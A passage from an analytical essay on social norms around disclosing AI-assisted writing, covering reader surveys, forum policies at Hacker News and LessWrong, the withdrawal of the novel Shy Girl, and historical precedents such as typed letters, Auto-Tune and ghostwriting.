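| The AI took the lead | 70% (assumed) | 32% |
| The writer steered the AI | 40% | 39% |

Readers and writers therefore disagree most about AI text that the writer didn't steer. Fang and colleagues conclude that steering the AI makes writers more inclined to disclose its use, but judging from the published standard errors, the rise from 32% to 39% could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that steering reassures readers but has little effect on writers' willingness to disclose.

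The researchers assigned the two roles at random, so differences between the people in each role are unlikely to explain the gap. People evidently see less need for a note when they imagine that the text is their own than when they imagine reading it. Fang and colleagues suggest that writers take too much of the credit for joint work, or that they stop noticing AI once it is built into their software. Participants only imagined their roles, and real writers also have a reputation or an income to protect.

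Fang and colleagues found that people who felt confident about using AI or about writing were less likely to think disclosure necessary. They treat this result as exploratory because they designed the study to test other factors. Similarly, in Bernoff's survey, the heaviest AI users were the least keen on labels for AI-assisted work.

The most common theme in participants' explanations was how the writer had used AI, which 407 of them mentioned. One saw no need for disclosure because using AI this way was like having "a friend to bounce ideas off". Participants also referred to their own standards or the absence of a rule (285), the purpose of the text (129) and what other people would think (102), and some gave more than one kind of reason. One participant in the last group wanted to be open about using AI but feared that readers would assume it had done more than it had. Raj and colleagues'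 experiments suggest that this fear is reasonable, since the label "a person using an AI model" counted against a story about as much as "an AI model" did.

### Six objections, and what a label would do about them

Fiction writers and readers explained their views at greater length in *Our Survey on Creativity, Writing, and Reading in the Age of AI* (Mizrach, 2026). Ellipsus, a writing platform for people who want to avoid AI, posted the questionnaire on social media in April 2026, and 5,202 people answered. Many came from fan fiction, in which fans write new stories about existing characters. Ellipsus's followers are likely to be more hostile to AI than most fan-fiction readers, so the survey is better evidence of people's reasons than of how common those reasons are.

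The objections in this survey and elsewhere fall into six broad kinds.

| Objection | Would disclosure settle it? |
|---|---|
| Deception | Yes, if readers learn in time and believe what they are told |
| Wasted reading time | Mostly, because readers can skip the text |
| Unreliability | Partly, because readers know to check, but the errors remain |
| Loss of contact with a person | Only if readers can see which words are the person's own |
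| Lack of effort | No |
| Harm to writers | No, though buyers could avoid the text in protest |

Readers can feel deceived when a writer discloses AI use too late. One Ellipsus respondent loved a story, then felt duped on learning from the notes at the end that AI had written it. A note at the top would have prevented that. But deception can't be the whole objection, because readers in the labelling experiments gave lower ratings to stories that the researchers had openly credited to AI.

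Readers complain about wasted time because a language model can now produce in seconds what takes ten minutes to read. Writing usually took longer than reading before, so a long message was some evidence that its author thought it worth the trouble. In CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), Max Spero asks why he should read a newsletter that its author didn't bother to write. Spero co-founded the company that sells the detector Pangram, so he profits from this worry, but several Ellipsus respondents say much the same about fiction.

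A label saves Spero time by letting him skip the newsletter. It doesn't resolve the objection of someone who thinks a writer *ought* to make an effort, because it only confirms that the writer did not. This may be why effort made no difference in the study by Fang and colleagues, since people can dislike laziness without thinking that a disclosure would put it right.

Loss of contact with a human writer is harder to define. When Ellipsus asked what distinguishes human writing from AI writing, nearly a third of the answers used the word "soul", which seems to cover emotion, memory and intention. Respondents often described a story as one half of a conversation. University of Melbourne's *A New York Times critic used AI to write his review* similarly argues that a critic might leave the information in a review to AI, but not the emotional response.

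People who talk about a text's soul are probably expressing a belief about where it came from, much like the authenticity that Raj and colleagues measured. If soul were visible on the page, readers in blind tests should have found it, but general readers often preferred the AI text. A general notice about AI can't give readers the human author they miss, though a more detailed one could at least show them which paragraphs a person wrote.

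Unreliability is a more practical objection. According to Northeastern University (2026), readers of Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI, found that some of its sources appeared to be invented, including quotations from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. An AI label might have prompted readers to check sooner, but Barrett would still have been misquoted. Fact-checking would settle this objection even without a label, and the objection is also the most likely to weaken as models become more accurate.

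Some objections are about harm to writers rather than to readers. Many Ellipsus respondents call it theft to train models on stories without permission, and one who had planned to post fiction online again in 2022 decided not to for this reason. Payment and consent might satisfy these writers, but a label on the finished book would help them only by letting sympathetic readers boycott it.

### What Hacker News and LessWrong allow

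Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, tells its members not to post AI-generated or AI-edited comments. Its stated reason is that "HN is for conversation between humans", which is the objection about lost contact. AIToolly's *Hacker News Updates Guidelines* (2026) dates the written rule to 11 March 2026.

LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, permits more. Its earlier rules, set out in *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, required members who used AI to help them write to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, verify and understand everything they included, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. Members could also post AI text in a labelled section that readers had to click to open.

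The moderators later decided that the style requirement had amounted to a ban, which they had enforced fairly consistently on new members but very inconsistently on established ones. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* replaces the requirement with marked blocks that show which model produced the text. Anything a model wrote belongs in a block, even if a person then edited it, and so does anything a person wrote and a model substantially revised.

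The columnist who wants to save the swimming pool would fare very differently on the two sites.

| How she uses AI | As a Hacker News comment | As a LessWrong post |
|---|---|---|
| It corrects her spelling | Forbidden, if the AI edits the comment | Allowed |
| It suggests arguments and she writes the text | Not covered by the wording of the rule | Allowed |
| It rewrites her draft heavily | Forbidden | Allowed in a marked block |
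| It drafts the column from a prompt | Forbidden | Allowed in a marked block |

Hacker News is stricter about AI proofreading than the public is. One advantage of a total ban is that nobody has to decide how much editing is too much. LessWrong's moderators do have to decide, and they define "substantially" only by saying they will know it when they see it.

LessWrong justifies the blocks by arguing that a post is a kind of testimony. Readers want to know what the author believes and why. If they ask why the author is so sure of a claim that a model wrote, the author may reread it and find that they aren't sure at all. Even edits that look light can cause this problem when a model adds a qualification or swaps a word and the author doesn't notice. On this view, the words misrepresent the author's beliefs whether or not the model has beliefs of its own.

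In the discussion below the announcement, Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, objected that the rule treated very different kinds of help alike. Nanda dictates a full draft, has Google's Gemini tidy it in the style of earlier posts, and then edits the result. As Nanda read the rule, several popular posts written this way would have needed the AI label. Nanda also said he would expect a block marked as AI to contain "slop", a common insult for careless AI text. An early adopter who writes with AI every day thus expected to judge other people's AI text more harshly when it was labelled.

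The moderators replied that Nanda's posts were fine. They regarded tidying dictation as different from generating text, and all four posts had scored zero on the site's detector. When Nanda proposed that authors simply declare that they stand behind every word, one moderator answered that people, including some highly rated members, were surprisingly bad at judging whether this was true. A detector now automatically rejects unmarked text that scores above a threshold, and the moderators were lowering that threshold.

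Another moderator wanted to go further and make the blocks look like quotations, so that a reader skimming the page could not mistake them for the author's own words. This moderator saw the main problem as that anyone who posts a sentence is vouching that it is worth reading, no matter whose opinion it expresses.

In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who was experimenting with language models years before ChatGPT, suggests a different test for such communities. People should have to improve AI text before they post it, unless they are presenting it as a sample of what a model can do. Gwern is concerned with whether the text is worth reading. This proposal would deal with wasted time and lack of effort, but it wouldn't help a reader who wants to know whose beliefs a sentence expresses.

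STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will allow authors to use AI in 2027 but require them to explain their work. They can meet this requirement only if they understand the proof, whether they or a model wrote it up. This suits mathematics, where readers care more about whether the author can defend an argument than about who chose the words, but it would be little use for a novel.

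### Does early exposure explain early strictness?

Hacker News objected to AI-generated comments before they became numerous. In a comment written before the formal rule, the moderator dang said that the site had never allowed generated comments, and linked to a statement from August 2020, when very few people could have flooded a forum with convincing AI text. Early exposure to AI text may help explain why these communities are strict, but its volume does not explain Hacker News's original objection.

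Volume may still explain why the site wrote the rule down. In the same comment, dang was reluctant to add it to the guidelines, partly because the technology was changing quickly and partly because members were handling the problem well. Around then, members were also complaining about replies that pasted in a chatbot's answer. One wrote in *Should "I asked $AI, and it said" replies be forbidden* that long AI texts got in the way of reading real people. At LessWrong, the moderators decided to lower the detector's threshold after reviewing submissions for several months, and one referred to a daily deluge from new users.

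A large volume of AI text doesn't by itself make a site strict about it. A large share of Amazon's new e-books contain AI text, yet Amazon neither bans them nor labels them for shoppers. It can earn money from an AI book that sells and loses little on one that doesn't. A forum's moderators have to read bad posts themselves, and they lose members if the discussion gets worse. A site's strictness probably depends on whether the extra text harms the people who run it, as well as on what the site is for. A fair test of the effect of volume would compare forums with the same purpose but different amounts of AI text.

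Early adopters also disagree with one another, as in the argument at LessWrong. Community rules mainly reflect what moderators will tolerate. The people who comment on those rules are the most active members, and their views may differ from those of the many who only read. A small minority can also do most of the enforcement, as with Wikipedia's warnings about suspected AI text.

### The withdrawal of *Shy Girl*

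Book publishing has fewer written rules, and *Shy Girl* shows what can happen when readers are the first to object. Mia Ballard self-published this horror novel in February 2025. It found an audience on TikTok and drew almost 5,000 ratings on Goodreads. Hachette, one of the world's largest publishers, then bought it, released it in Britain that autumn and planned an American edition for spring 2026.

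Some readers had begun to suspect AI. According to FutureParty's *Shy Girl Novel Is Pulled From Publishing*, they pointed to nonsensical metaphors and odd, repetitive phrasing. A long Reddit post compared the prose with ChatGPT's habits, and a critical YouTube video more than two and a half hours long drew 1.2 million views. One Reddit user quoted in The Daily Dot's *The book is dead* said that the word "sharp" appeared 186 times. Such repetition is a fair complaint about a novel, but it doesn't show that AI wrote it, because human authors repeat themselves too.

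In January 2026, Spero ran the text through Pangram and announced that 78% of it appeared to be AI-generated. The *New York Times* then did its own analysis with several detectors. Publishers Weekly (2026) reports that Hachette cancelled the American edition and withdrew the British one on 19 March, shortly after the newspaper approached it with the evidence. This was apparently the first time a major publisher had pulled a commercial novel over evidence of AI use, according to the *New York Times* report quoted in The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books*.

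Ballard denies using AI to write the book. In a comment on the YouTube video, she said she could not afford a professional editor, so she had accepted help from a member of her writing group. This person changed much of the wording, and Ballard later came to suspect that they had also put parts of the book through an AI tool. Some later reports describe the editor as an acquaintance she had hired. Ballard told the *New York Times* she was taking legal action. Sceptical readers replied that she should have noticed such extensive changes.

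Pangram's score can't settle this dispute, because a detector examines wording and can't tell who put a passage through a model. If Ballard's account is right, some of the text was AI-generated but the author deceived nobody. It is also unclear which edition Pangram tested. The Drey Dossier, a blog, found links to a book piracy site throughout the copy in Pangram's public report. The links are unlikely to explain a score of 78%, but the edition could matter, since Ballard said Hachette's version didn't have the editing problems of the self-published one.

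Hachette said it was protecting "original creative expression and storytelling". It requires authors to submit original work and asks them to disclose any use of AI, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Hachette Book Group shelves “Shy Girl” horror novel* (2026). Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, told Publishers Weekly that such decisions tend to reflect the market more than a purely ethical principle. Copyright may have been another motive. University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) notes that American law protects only work with a human author, so a publisher might have been unable to stop others from copying the book.

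Most of the readers The Daily Dot quoted were relieved, and one said it would be insulting to expect people to pay for the novel. But these readers had joined an online argument about AI, and thousands of others had rated the book without taking part. A label on the self-published edition might have addressed the accusation of deception, but only if Ballard had known there was anything to disclose.

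### The fear of a false accusation

Nearly half of respondents to the Ellipsus survey worry that someone could mistake their work for AI. Some have stopped posting stories publicly or share them only with trusted friends. Others now choose simpler words, cut out dashes and add deliberate mistakes, often believing that this makes their writing worse.

The survey measures fear of being accused of using AI, but Ellipsus does not report how many respondents have been accused. Accusations were uncommon in the Amazon reviews that Dibia collected, but they may be more common in fan fiction, where respondents describe a "witch hunt". Even if accusations are rare, the fear is reasonable, because most readers recognise AI text little better than chance and an accused writer has no simple way to prove innocence.

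A case from July 2026 shows how much can depend on a writer's ability to prove how a book was written. Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in chemistry, lost a two-book deal for a first crime novel, reported at $2.4 million, after rumours of AI use. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), his agents said they could no longer confirm how the manuscript had developed and indicated that parts of his account had changed. OECD's *Author Loses $2M Book Deal After AI Use Allegations Spark Controversy* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives a similar reason.

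Falade denies that AI wrote the book. He says he has dated drafts, notes and messages that show how it developed, and that he used a language model only for research, including the chemistry of disposing of a body. His agents had not run the manuscript through an AI detector, but others did. One report counted 46 long dashes and 18 sentences built on the same contrast, but many human writers have the same habits.

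Falade and Ballard, who are both Black, have said that race affected how people treated them. Falade objected to an assumption that a Black writer's successful work could not be their own. Two cases are too few to establish how often this happens, and the available accounts don't allow a comparison with white authors under similar suspicion. The Drey Dossier also cites a Stanford study in which detectors wrongly flagged non-native English speakers more often than native speakers. Newer detectors make fewer mistakes overall, but their error rate could still be higher for some groups.

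Rules that require authors to disclose AI use do not help those who used none, because they have nothing to disclose and suspicious readers may think they are hiding something. Many Ellipsus respondents would like a way to vouch for human work. The Society of Authors, Britain's largest writers' union, has launched a "human authored" logo for this purpose, according to the University of Liverpool article. If such a logo rests only on the author's word, it will not persuade readers who already think the author is lying. Drafts and notes are stronger evidence, but Falade's case suggests that even an author who kept them may struggle to satisfy a publisher.

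## How norms about earlier technologies settled

People have objected to new tools for writing, speaking and singing before, and many of those objections faded. Some nineteenth-century readers took a typed letter as an insult, and early callers to answering machines thought them rude. People came to accept most of these tools, though not for every use. A few practices, such as secretly hiring someone to write a medical paper, met more opposition once outsiders learned how common they were.

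### What people believe about one another

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, defines a social norm by what its followers believe about other people. Suppose the people in a village write their own letters of condolence. By her definition, this is a social norm if enough villagers know the rule and prefer to follow it only if they believe that enough of their neighbours follow it and that enough expect them to follow it too. The first belief is about the **descriptive norm**, or what most people do, and the second is about the **injunctive norm**, or what most people approve of. Some villagers will conform only if they also think the neighbours might punish a lapse. A villager who would write her own letters whatever the neighbours did or thought is following a personal principle.

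Such a norm can weaken if the villagers find out either that their neighbours have stopped writing their own letters or that nobody minds if people stop.

Both beliefs can be wrong. Bicchieri cites interviews from the early 1970s in which the Oregon landlords interviewed were all willing to rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would be. An extreme form of this mistake is **pluralistic ignorance**, in which people privately dislike a norm, follow it in public, and each think they are alone in disliking it.

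People's beliefs about what others do can also conflict with their beliefs about what others think is right, as when most writers disapprove of AI but use it anyway. Bicchieri and Xiao, in *Do the Right Thing*, studied such conflicts with a game in which one player decides how much money to share with a stranger. Players' beliefs about what others had done predicted how much they gave. Once the researchers accounted for those beliefs, players' beliefs about what others thought was right made no significant difference.

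People can copy only what they know about, though. Bicchieri suggests that norms about private behaviour may last longer than others because nobody sees who is breaking them, then collapse quickly once people learn how widely they are broken. Writing with a language model is private in this sense because most readers cannot recognise the result.

### How one person can hold back the rest

People differ in how many others must do something before they will do it too. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) called this number a person's threshold. It is the point at which the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

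Granovetter gives the example of a hundred people in a square who might riot. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window without waiting for anybody. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins in, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but the riot ends there because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters.

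| Round | Rioters when the thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | Rioters when the thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |

To calculate the result for any group, let *F(x)* be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then:

*share who have joined by the next round = F(share who have joined so far)*

The process stops when the two shares are equal. In the first crowd, two people have thresholds of 1 or lower, so one rioter becomes two. In the second, only one person does, so the number of rioters stays at one.

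The average threshold is 49.5 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second. A survey would find the same attitudes in both, yet one crowd would riot and the other would have a single rioter. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does.

Less artificial groups can be just as unpredictable. Granovetter assumed that thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25 and varied only their spread. As the spread widened, the number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

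In real groups, the outcome may depend somewhat less on such tiny differences, since people don't follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can have this effect. If anybody in the second crowd joined on a whim after the first window broke, there would be two rioters, and everyone else would follow.

### Admitting to AI use while others keep quiet

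Suppose that 100 novelists all use AI, and each will say so publicly once a certain number of others have. If their thresholds run from 0 to 99, each admission prompts the next until all 100 are open about it. But if the novelist with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one novelist would ever admit it, and it would look to readers as if only one used AI.

In BookBub's survey, 45 of every 100 authors used AI, but only about 12 told their readers. An author who would disclose her use if she knew of 20 other users sees only about 12, so she stays silent. This keeps the visible number low for everyone else.

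Hearing from a writers' association that there are 45 users would be more than enough if she was waiting to know that she wasn't the only one. It might not be enough if she was waiting for others to face the criticism first, since there are still only 12 people doing that.

The same survey would also give her a reason to stay quiet. Of every 100 authors, 55 did not use AI, and about 46 of those 55 (84%) called using it unethical. Publicity can show people that a practice is common while confirming that many others disapprove of it.

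People may give more weight to what their friends do. In another of Granovetter's examples, 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined a riot, and a bystander has a threshold of 50%. If 15 of the bystander's 20 friends are among the rioters and each friend counts double, the bystander in effect sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. Authors who confide in one another could come to treat using AI as normal within a writers' group while still hiding it from readers.

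Granovetter's model treats people's thresholds as fixed, but authors watch what happens to those who go first. An author may be willing to disclose AI use after fewer others have done so if readers don't object to the earlier disclosures, and may wait for more if a publisher withdraws a novel, as Hachette did with *Shy Girl*. The first people to disclose also suffer most, because they lose trust while the practice still looks unusual.

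### How arguments about technology end

Threshold models explain how a practice spreads, but they explain little about how people stop arguing over it. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) called the end of a dispute about a technology *closure*. It happens when the groups involved see the problem as solved, whether or not an engineer would agree.

Sometimes a manufacturer declares the problem solved without solving it. An advertisement for the Facile bicycle promised riders "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position made it dangerous.

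In other cases, people come to see the technology as the answer to a different problem. John Dunlop's air-filled tyre was meant to reduce vibration. Most engineers thought it was a monstrosity, the public found it ugly and funny, and sporting cyclists didn't regard vibration as a problem. Then somebody fitted air tyres to a racing bicycle. Spectators laughed until it beat all its rivals, and soon no serious racer used anything else. The sporting cyclists and the public accepted the tyre because it was fast, without agreeing that they needed a smoother ride.

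AI writing could gain acceptance in a similar way. Many Germans who would not read a novel written by AI favour using AI to translate books, perhaps because they think it would solve the lack of translations. But cyclists could point to race results that nobody could dispute, and literature has no equivalent. Mark Lawrence lost a blind test to ChatGPT, but even that did not persuade him to read AI fiction.

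According to *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later assessment of this theory, closure comes when a design no longer poses a problem for any relevant group. Whether closure has occurred therefore depends on which groups count as relevant. Readers and booksellers might be satisfied with AI novels while the writers whose books trained the models are not.

People come to accept other technologies by making them part of a routine. The media scholar Roger Silverstone and his colleagues called this *domestication*, after the taming of animals. *Roger Silverstone's legacies* (Haddon, 2007) describes its four stages. A household manages the device's entry into the home (appropriation), finds a place for it (objectification), fits it into daily routines (incorporation) and shows it to others in ways that say something about the household (conversion). Family members often argue about the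 rules, and some households reject the device.

Once enough people have made a device part of their daily lives, it can become hard to refuse. In *Taken for grantedness*, Ling compares mobile phones with clocks and cars and finds four things in common: a critical mass of users, a set of ideas that justifies the technology, changes in how people organise their lives around it, and an expectation that others will use it too. In *The mobile phone (and texts) as a taken for granted mediation* (2014), Ling adds that people who can't be reached by phone may face mild reproach because they make it harder for others to arrange things.

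This pressure exists because one person's phone is useful to everybody who wants to reach them. AI can create similar pressure at work, where a colleague who takes two days to write a routine report without it holds up everyone else. The pressure should be much weaker for fiction, since readers gain little from a novelist's use of AI unless they are impatient for the next book.

Some arguments about a technology end only because people start worrying about another one. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) examines worries about new media and young people. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941, the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children in a study were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Similar fears followed about comic books, television, video games and social media.

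Orben divides each panic into four stages. The public becomes worried, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no theory that carries over from the previous technology. Before they can offer much guidance, a newer technology becomes the main concern. Hardly anyone now worries about radio dramas, but the research on radio did not end the worry.

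Orben's cases are mostly about harm to children, whereas many objections to AI writing are about where the text came from. Even so, people could lose interest in AI writing when something newer alarms them, so fewer complaints wouldn't be enough to show that readers have come to approve of it.

### Typed letters

The first Remington typewriter came out in 1874. According to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series, people enjoyed watching demonstrations in shops but saw little use for the machine at home, and Remington had sold only 5,000 by 1880. A good handwritten letter marked its writer as a lady or gentleman, while a typed one looked like a printed advertisement. One man took his first typed letter as a suggestion that he could not read handwriting, and wrote back to say that he could. In March 1892 a Montana newspaper lamented the loss of the handwritten note, in an item reproduced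 in *Lamenting the handwritten word…* on History's Newsstand Blog.

By 1898, typing had already replaced handwriting in business but not in social letters, according to an article from that year described in Pessimists Archive's *The Prejudice Against Typewritten Letters*. The writer saw no reason why social letters should not soon follow, arguing that typing was easier to read and that clearer addresses would mean less undeliverable mail.

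This prediction was much too early. N.Z. Press Association's *Typewritten Letters* (December 1959) reported from London that people were only then overcoming the old prejudice against typed personal letters. The report, based on an article in *The Times*, linked the change to the growing number of typewriters in British homes. Businesses had accepted typed letters within 24 years of the first Remington, but private correspondents in Britain were still getting used to them after 85 years.

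The spread of home typewriters fits the threshold model, because each typed letter from a friend made the next one less surprising. With typewriters at home, fewer people also had to ask a secretary to type a private letter, so a typed letter became weaker evidence that somebody else had handled it.

The rule that personal letters must be handwritten has narrowed mostly to condolences and thank-you notes, for which many etiquette guides still recommend handwriting. An undated letter to the advice column Dear Abby, reprinted in Etiquipedia's *Etiquette and Typed Correspondence* (2024), came from someone with arthritis who could type but hardly hold a pen. The writer knew that etiquette required all personal letters to be handwritten, and asked whether to explain the typing each time. Even Emily Post, the best-known American authority on manners, sent typed personal letters, which she signed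 by hand. For letters other than condolences and thank-you notes, the advice column Etiquetteer suggests that typing may now be more welcome than bad handwriting.

Typing is a weak precedent for AI-generated text, however. A typewriter changes how the words look, but the sender still chooses them.

### Answering machines, online dating and Auto-Tune

**Answering machines** spread through American homes in the 1980s. Callers disliked talking to a machine, and many hung up without leaving a message. They also suspected, often correctly, that the owner was at home and listening to find out who was calling.

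About a quarter of US households had an answering machine in the late 1980s, and more than half had one by the mid-1990s. As the machines spread, callers came to rely on them and found an unanswered phone more annoying than reaching a machine. This is the mechanism Ling describes, and it took roughly fifteen years. The norm that remained was that the owner should call back.

Americans were less tolerant of recorded voices that make calls than of those that answer them. A 1991 federal law banned most recorded sales calls to homes unless the person had agreed to receive them, and in 2024 the regulator confirmed that the law also covers AI-generated voices. An answering machine greeting saves the caller a second attempt, whereas a recorded sales call interrupts the person who answers and costs the seller almost nothing.

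The evidence on **online dating** is better, because Pew Research Center asked Americans the same questions several times. Match.com, one of the first large dating sites, opened in 1995, and many people at first thought that only desperate people would use such a site.

| Year | Agree that online dating is a good way to meet people | Agree that people who use dating sites are desperate |
|---|---|---|
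| 2005 | 44% | 29% |
| 2013 | 59% | 21% |
| 2015 | 59% | 23% |

The figures for 2005 and 2013 cover internet users. Majority approval therefore took less than 18 years, and it came when only about one internet user in ten had tried online dating. Meanwhile, the share of Americans who knew an online dater rose from 31% in 2005 to 42% in 2013, and the share who knew someone with a long-term partner from a dating site rose from 15% to 29%. Successful couples probably changed opinions more than the number of users did, though the surveys can't prove it.

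Approval of online dating levelled off between 2013 and 2015 even as use grew, and some people still thought its users were desperate. On a different question, the share who considered it a safe way to meet people fell from 53% in 2019 to 48% in 2022. Online dating became ordinary, but people still worried about being deceived. The norm that remained is that a profile should be truthful and its photograph should show the person who turns up.

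**Auto-Tune** is software that corrects a singer's pitch. Antares released it in 1997, and Cher's song "Believe" made its most extreme setting famous a year later. The song's producers at first told a music technology magazine that they had used a different device, apparently to keep their method secret.

Critics objected that Auto-Tune let people who couldn't sing pass as singers. The complaints were loudest around 2009, when Jay-Z released a song announcing the death of Auto-Tune and the band Death Cab for Cutie wore blue ribbons to the Grammy Awards in protest. But T-Pain, Kanye West and others were already using it openly as an effect. By the late 2010s, about twenty years after its release, it was an ordinary sound in pop and hip-hop.

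Auto-Tune's history closely resembles the air tyre's. Antares sold the software as a way to repair mistakes, and listeners came to accept it as a way to make a new sound. The robotic voice also deceives nobody, since any listener can hear it. Subtle correction is common too, but listeners mostly don't notice it, so it is harder to judge whether they accept it.

People still object to pitch correction when they are judging the singer. In 2010, viewers of the British talent show *The X Factor* complained when they noticed it on a contestant's audition, and Simon Cowell reportedly banned it from later episodes. Some singers have also advertised that they don't use it. Allison Moorer put a sticker on a 2002 album saying that it contained no pitch correction. The Society of Authors now offers a similar label, a logo for human-written books.

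### Practices that did not win plain acceptance

Pop singers have mimed on television and in videos for decades, and drag performers built an art form on miming. But when the producer Frank Farian admitted in 1990 that Rob Pilatus and Fab Morvan of Milli Vanilli had not sung on their hit album, the duo lost their Grammy Award for best new artist within days. A legal settlement let American buyers claim a partial refund. Some of the real singers then released an album as the Real Milli Vanilli, but it sold far fewer copies.

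The new album's poor sales suggest that buyers wanted the two performers they had seen, as well as genuine singers. They had evidently assumed that the faces and voices belonged together.

Singers can get into trouble for passing off a recording as a live performance, even when the voice is their own. On *Saturday Night Live* in 2004, the wrong vocal track began to play before Ashlee Simpson had started to sing, and she was mocked for years. Since 2005, China has forbidden singers to deceive paying audiences by miming. Elsewhere, many concerts use some recorded vocals, and fans disagree about how much is too much. After half a century of miming, whether it is acceptable still depends on what the organisers have led the audience to expect.

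Ghostwriting is the closest precedent for AI-generated text, because someone other than the named author chooses the words. It is centuries old, but people have never settled on a single rule for it. Voters know that politicians employ speechwriters, and readers of celebrity memoirs seldom expect the celebrity to have written every sentence.

Medical research settled on the opposite norm. Court documents released in 2009 showed that the drug company Wyeth had paid a writing firm to prepare papers favourable to hormone therapy, which academics then signed as authors. The *New York Times* counted 26 such papers, published between 1998 and 2005. Doctors who read them could not tell that the manufacturer had paid for them.

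The practice was already common, but these revelations did not make it respectable. In a survey of authors in six leading medical journals, 11.5% of articles from 1996 and 7.9% of those from 2008 had an unnamed writer or contributor who deserved credit. Journals now usually accept help from a professional writer if the listed authors name the writer, disclose who paid, and take responsibility for the contents. In 2023, the committee that sets authorship standards for many medical journals added that a chatbot cannot be an author because it can't be responsible for the work.

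**Doping in professional cycling** is a harder test of the idea that a hidden practice becomes acceptable once it is public. For years, many leading riders secretly took banned drugs. In 2012 the authorities stripped Lance Armstrong of seven Tour de France titles and left them vacant, partly because suspicion extended to so many of his rivals. By then everybody knew that doping had been widespread, but the sport tightened its rules instead of relaxing them.

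This limits what the threshold model can predict about AI. If every novelist who uses AI admitted it, readers might conclude that using AI was normal, or that the problem was worse than they had thought.

### What the audience is paying for

The accepted and rejected cases often involve the same technique, which makes them easier to compare.

| Technique | Usually accepted | Often rejected | What the audience relies on when it objects |
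|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | Most letters | A condolence note | The sender's effort |
| Pitch correction | A pop recording | A singing contest | The contestant's skill and effort |
| Miming | A music video | A concert sold as live | A performance on the night |
| A hired writer | A politician's speech | A medical paper that doesn't name the writer | The authors' testimony and responsibility |

People seem to tolerate a technique until it replaces the thing for which they give their money, attention or trust. That may be a person's own effort, as with a condolence note, or their testimony, as with a dating profile, where they vouch for something they know or have experienced. It may also be someone's responsibility for the contents if they turn out to be wrong.

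Concealment matters most when it hides the absence of something the audience thought it was getting. Few listeners cared that the producers of "Believe" had lied about how they made the record, but buyers went to court over Milli Vanilli, whose producer had lied about who was singing.

Celebrity memoirs are only an apparent exception. Readers buy them for testimony, and the memories still come from the celebrity, who also answers for them. Readers would have a much better reason to complain if a ghostwriter had made up the celebrity's childhood. Similarly, a politician is still responsible for a promise that a speechwriter thought of.

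John F. Kennedy's *Profiles in Courage* won a Pulitzer Prize in 1957, and the columnist Drew Pearson said on television that year that Kennedy had not written it. Kennedy threatened to sue, and the network issued a retraction. Theodore Sorensen, who worked for Kennedy, acknowledged in 2008 that he had drafted most of the chapters. Sorensen's work on Kennedy's speeches never caused a comparable dispute, presumably because senators don't receive literary prizes for speeches. Yet the Pulitzer was never withdrawn, so even an author who breaks an expectation of effort doesn't always face consequences.

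Recorded sales calls fit the theory less well, because people object to them mainly for how many a machine can make, regardless of what they expected of the caller. AI text can be a nuisance for the same reason, and LessWrong's moderators complain about its volume as well as its authorship.

The theory also risks explaining any rejection after the event, because it is easy to say that the audience must have valued whatever was missing. A fair test would ask people, before they learn about the tool, what they value.

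The research on AI writing partly meets that standard because it compares kinds of text instead of starting from scandals. As the theory predicts, AI involvement damaged trust most in personal messages, where effort and sincerity matter most, but hardly weakened policy arguments, which readers could judge for themselves. Most Americans were also indifferent to learning that a customer service agent was a chatbot.

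If the theory is right, norms for AI writing will differ by genre. People will probably come to accept it fairly easily in instructions, routine reports and customer service. In expert advice they will probably insist that a named person answer for the contents, and in apologies or memoirs they will probably keep objecting if the feelings or memories are not the author's own. Fiction is the hardest to predict because readers want different things from it. Some want a puzzle and may not care who devised it, while others want contact with another mind, which they would lose if an AI wrote the story.

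### Precedents chosen for their happy endings

People who expect AI writing to become acceptable often point to earlier fears that now look silly. *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), a podcast from the technology policy institute ITIF, blames generations of "fear mongers" for alarm about everything from bicycles to email. Pessimists Archive's *Too Much Too Much* uses Orben's cycle to argue that society worries about novels, finds them harmless, and then repeats the process with radio and television.

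Orben, however, concludes that evidence didn't relieve any of these worries and that people transferred them to the next technology instead. A fear that nobody holds any more may have been wrong, or partly right about something people learned to live with.

The larger problem is that writers tend to choose examples that survived, such as typewriters and novels. Rejected tools usually disappear along with the arguments about them, so they rarely come to mind as precedents.

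Selective memory can make outright acceptance seem more common than it was. Suppose that 100 new practices met with objections, and that 50 were accepted outright, 30 were accepted with conditions and 20 were prohibited. If writers remember 80% of the practices accepted outright but only 20% of the others, they will remember 40 of the former and ten of the latter. Outright acceptance will then seem to be the outcome in 80% of cases instead of 50%.

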